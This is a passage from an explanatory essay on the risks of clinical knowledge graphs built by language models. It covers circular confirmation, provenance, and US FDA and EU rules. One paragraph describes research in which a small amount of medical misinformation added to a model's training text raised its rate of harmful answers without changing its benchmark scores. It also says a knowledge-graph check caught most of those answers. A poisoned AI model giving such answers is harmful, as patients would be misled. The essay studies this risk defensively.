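Suppose a doctor thinks that a claim has a 60% chance of being true. An independent graph that contains 90% of true claims of this type and 10% of false ones also contains this claim. The probability rises to:

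(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 93%

If the 60% was based on a model's answer and the same model wrote the graph, the match might leave the probability at 60%. The doctor would see the same confirmation on the screen in both cases. Using a different model to write the graph helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes.

The loop can also arise when developers train a new model on text that repeats generated triples, because the new model's output may then appear to confirm them. GraphCare avoided part of this problem because its graph included UMLS triples and the researchers tested its predictions against real patients' outcomes.

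In *Biomedical knowledge graph-optimized prompt generation for large language models*, Soman, Rose and colleagues (2024) used a more independent source. Their graph, SPOKE, combines 41 databases, and most of its content comes from curated experimental data. They retrieved a treatment relation only if the drug had reached at least phase 3, the stage of large clinical trials, and they passed each relation's source to the model. A filter like this would probably have removed the fluoxetine triple from the constructed example, but it could still let through a drug that failed its phase 3 trial.

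Independent sources can also contain false claims, because fabricated papers get into the medical literature. When software extracts triples from these papers, the false claims appear to have good provenance, and several such papers can make a claim seem well supported. Curators can delete the affected triples when a journal retracts a paper, but only if the graph records which paper each triple came from.

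False text can also affect the models. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues, who added a very small amount of medical misinformation to a model's training text. The model gave harmful answers more often, but its scores on standard benchmarks did not change. Comparing the answers with a biomedical knowledge graph caught most of the harmful ones. This check would fail if the graph contained the same misinformation.

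### US guidance on decision support

In the United States, much depends on whether a doctor can check the reasons for a recommendation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document dated 29 January, explains the four criteria that exempt software must meet. The last column applies them to software that suggests drugs from a knowledge graph:

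| Criterion | Requirement | Software that suggests drugs from a graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns such as genetic sequences | Passes if it uses only diagnoses and similar records |
| 2 | It uses medical information about the patient or from accepted sources | Doubtful if a model wrote the triples from memory |
| 3 | It supports a health professional's decision without directing it | Passes if it lists options for a professional |
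| 4 | The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation | Fails if the triples lack sources |

The second criterion covers information such as peer-reviewed studies, clinical guidelines and material independently verified as accurate and complete enough. An unsourced triple seems to fit this description poorly, however accurate the model is on average. FDA does not discuss triples that a language model generated from memory, so the verdicts in the table are inferences.

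For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends a plain-language description of the method, the data behind it and the results of any validation studies. The output should also identify missing patient information for the professional. The guidance isn't binding, so developers can use other approaches that achieve the same purpose.

Two of FDA's examples, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces in a transcript, show how much sources matter. Both programs rank authorised treatments using a database of clinical studies. The cancer program provides the full studies, identifies those that best match the patient and lists the drugs' warnings, so it can be exempt. The depression program does none of this, so it is a device, even though FDA does not claim that any of its information is false.

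Another example is a warning against giving a non-selective beta-blocker, such as propranolol, to a patient with asthma. Software that gives this warning can be exempt if it also meets the fourth criterion. Software that relies on a graph with the false triple "propranolol, treats, asthma" could give the opposite advice.

Software that fails a criterion is a device, and FDA may require evidence that it is safe and effective before it goes on sale. Software that advises patients directly is a device in any case.

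FDA also considers automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. This bias is worse when people have little time to think, so software for time-critical decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that FDA has not defined when a decision is time-critical. Treating an asthma attack is time-critical, but choosing a long-term drug for restless legs probably isn't. Covington also lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address, although FDA does ask developers to describe any AI methods they use.

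### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on high-risk AI systems, including risk management, record-keeping, data quality and human oversight. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists individually, such as triaging emergency patients. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, which under the original Act included much medical software.

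The EU's medical device law applies to such software during the delay. The AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so a tool that only suggests experiments could avoid duties that would apply if a hospital used the same graph to choose treatments.

### Whether fabrication is the main barrier

Fabrication is arguably the main barrier to clinical use. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a 2026 review of 11 studies, found that only two had measured hallucination and none had tested a model prospectively in clinical care. The reviewers call the missing error measurements the central obstacle. Fabrication is also much of the reason the other safeguards are needed, since triples that were certain to be true would not need review.

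Reducing the rate of fabricated triples is broadly enough for research leads and curators' drafts, because it saves time. It would not be enough for patient care. If 99% of a graph's triples were true, a doctor would still need some way to tell whether the one on the screen was among the other 1%. FDA's depression example fails because it lacks reviewable evidence, even though all its treatments are authorised. A true triple can also mislead a doctor if it leaves out the dose or the type of patient.

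A better model does not necessarily solve the provenance problem. Developers can ask it to cite a source for each triple, but if it answers from memory, it may invent the citation as well. Extracting triples from text or searching the literature is a safer way to supply a source.

Review also takes a lot of time. At one minute each, even GraphCare's 65,993 generated triples would take half a year of full-time work. Automated checks require less human effort but can slow a system down. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* cites a system whose hallucination rate fell from about 10% to 3% when web searches became mandatory, but whose responses then took three to five times as long. That delay matters a great deal at a bedside but little when curators build a graph overnight. Provenance makes review faster because a person can read one cited passage instead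 of searching the literature.

Liability is the least settled of these issues. In the fluoxetine example, the injured patient might blame the doctor, the hospital, the software company, the people who built the graph or the developer of the language model. In malpractice cases, American courts generally consider whether the doctor acted as a reasonable doctor would have, and following a computer's advice is not a complete defence. The FDA's fourth criterion also depends on doctors using their own judgement. A doctor who receives a suggestion without a source is therefore responsible for checking it but lacks the means to do so.

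In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive covers software in products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Courts can presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive does not treat information by itself as a product, so it may not cover a graph that researchers publish as a plain data file. A company that builds the graph into prescribing software would have a much weaker case for exemption and would need to know where each triple came from before accepting the liability risk.
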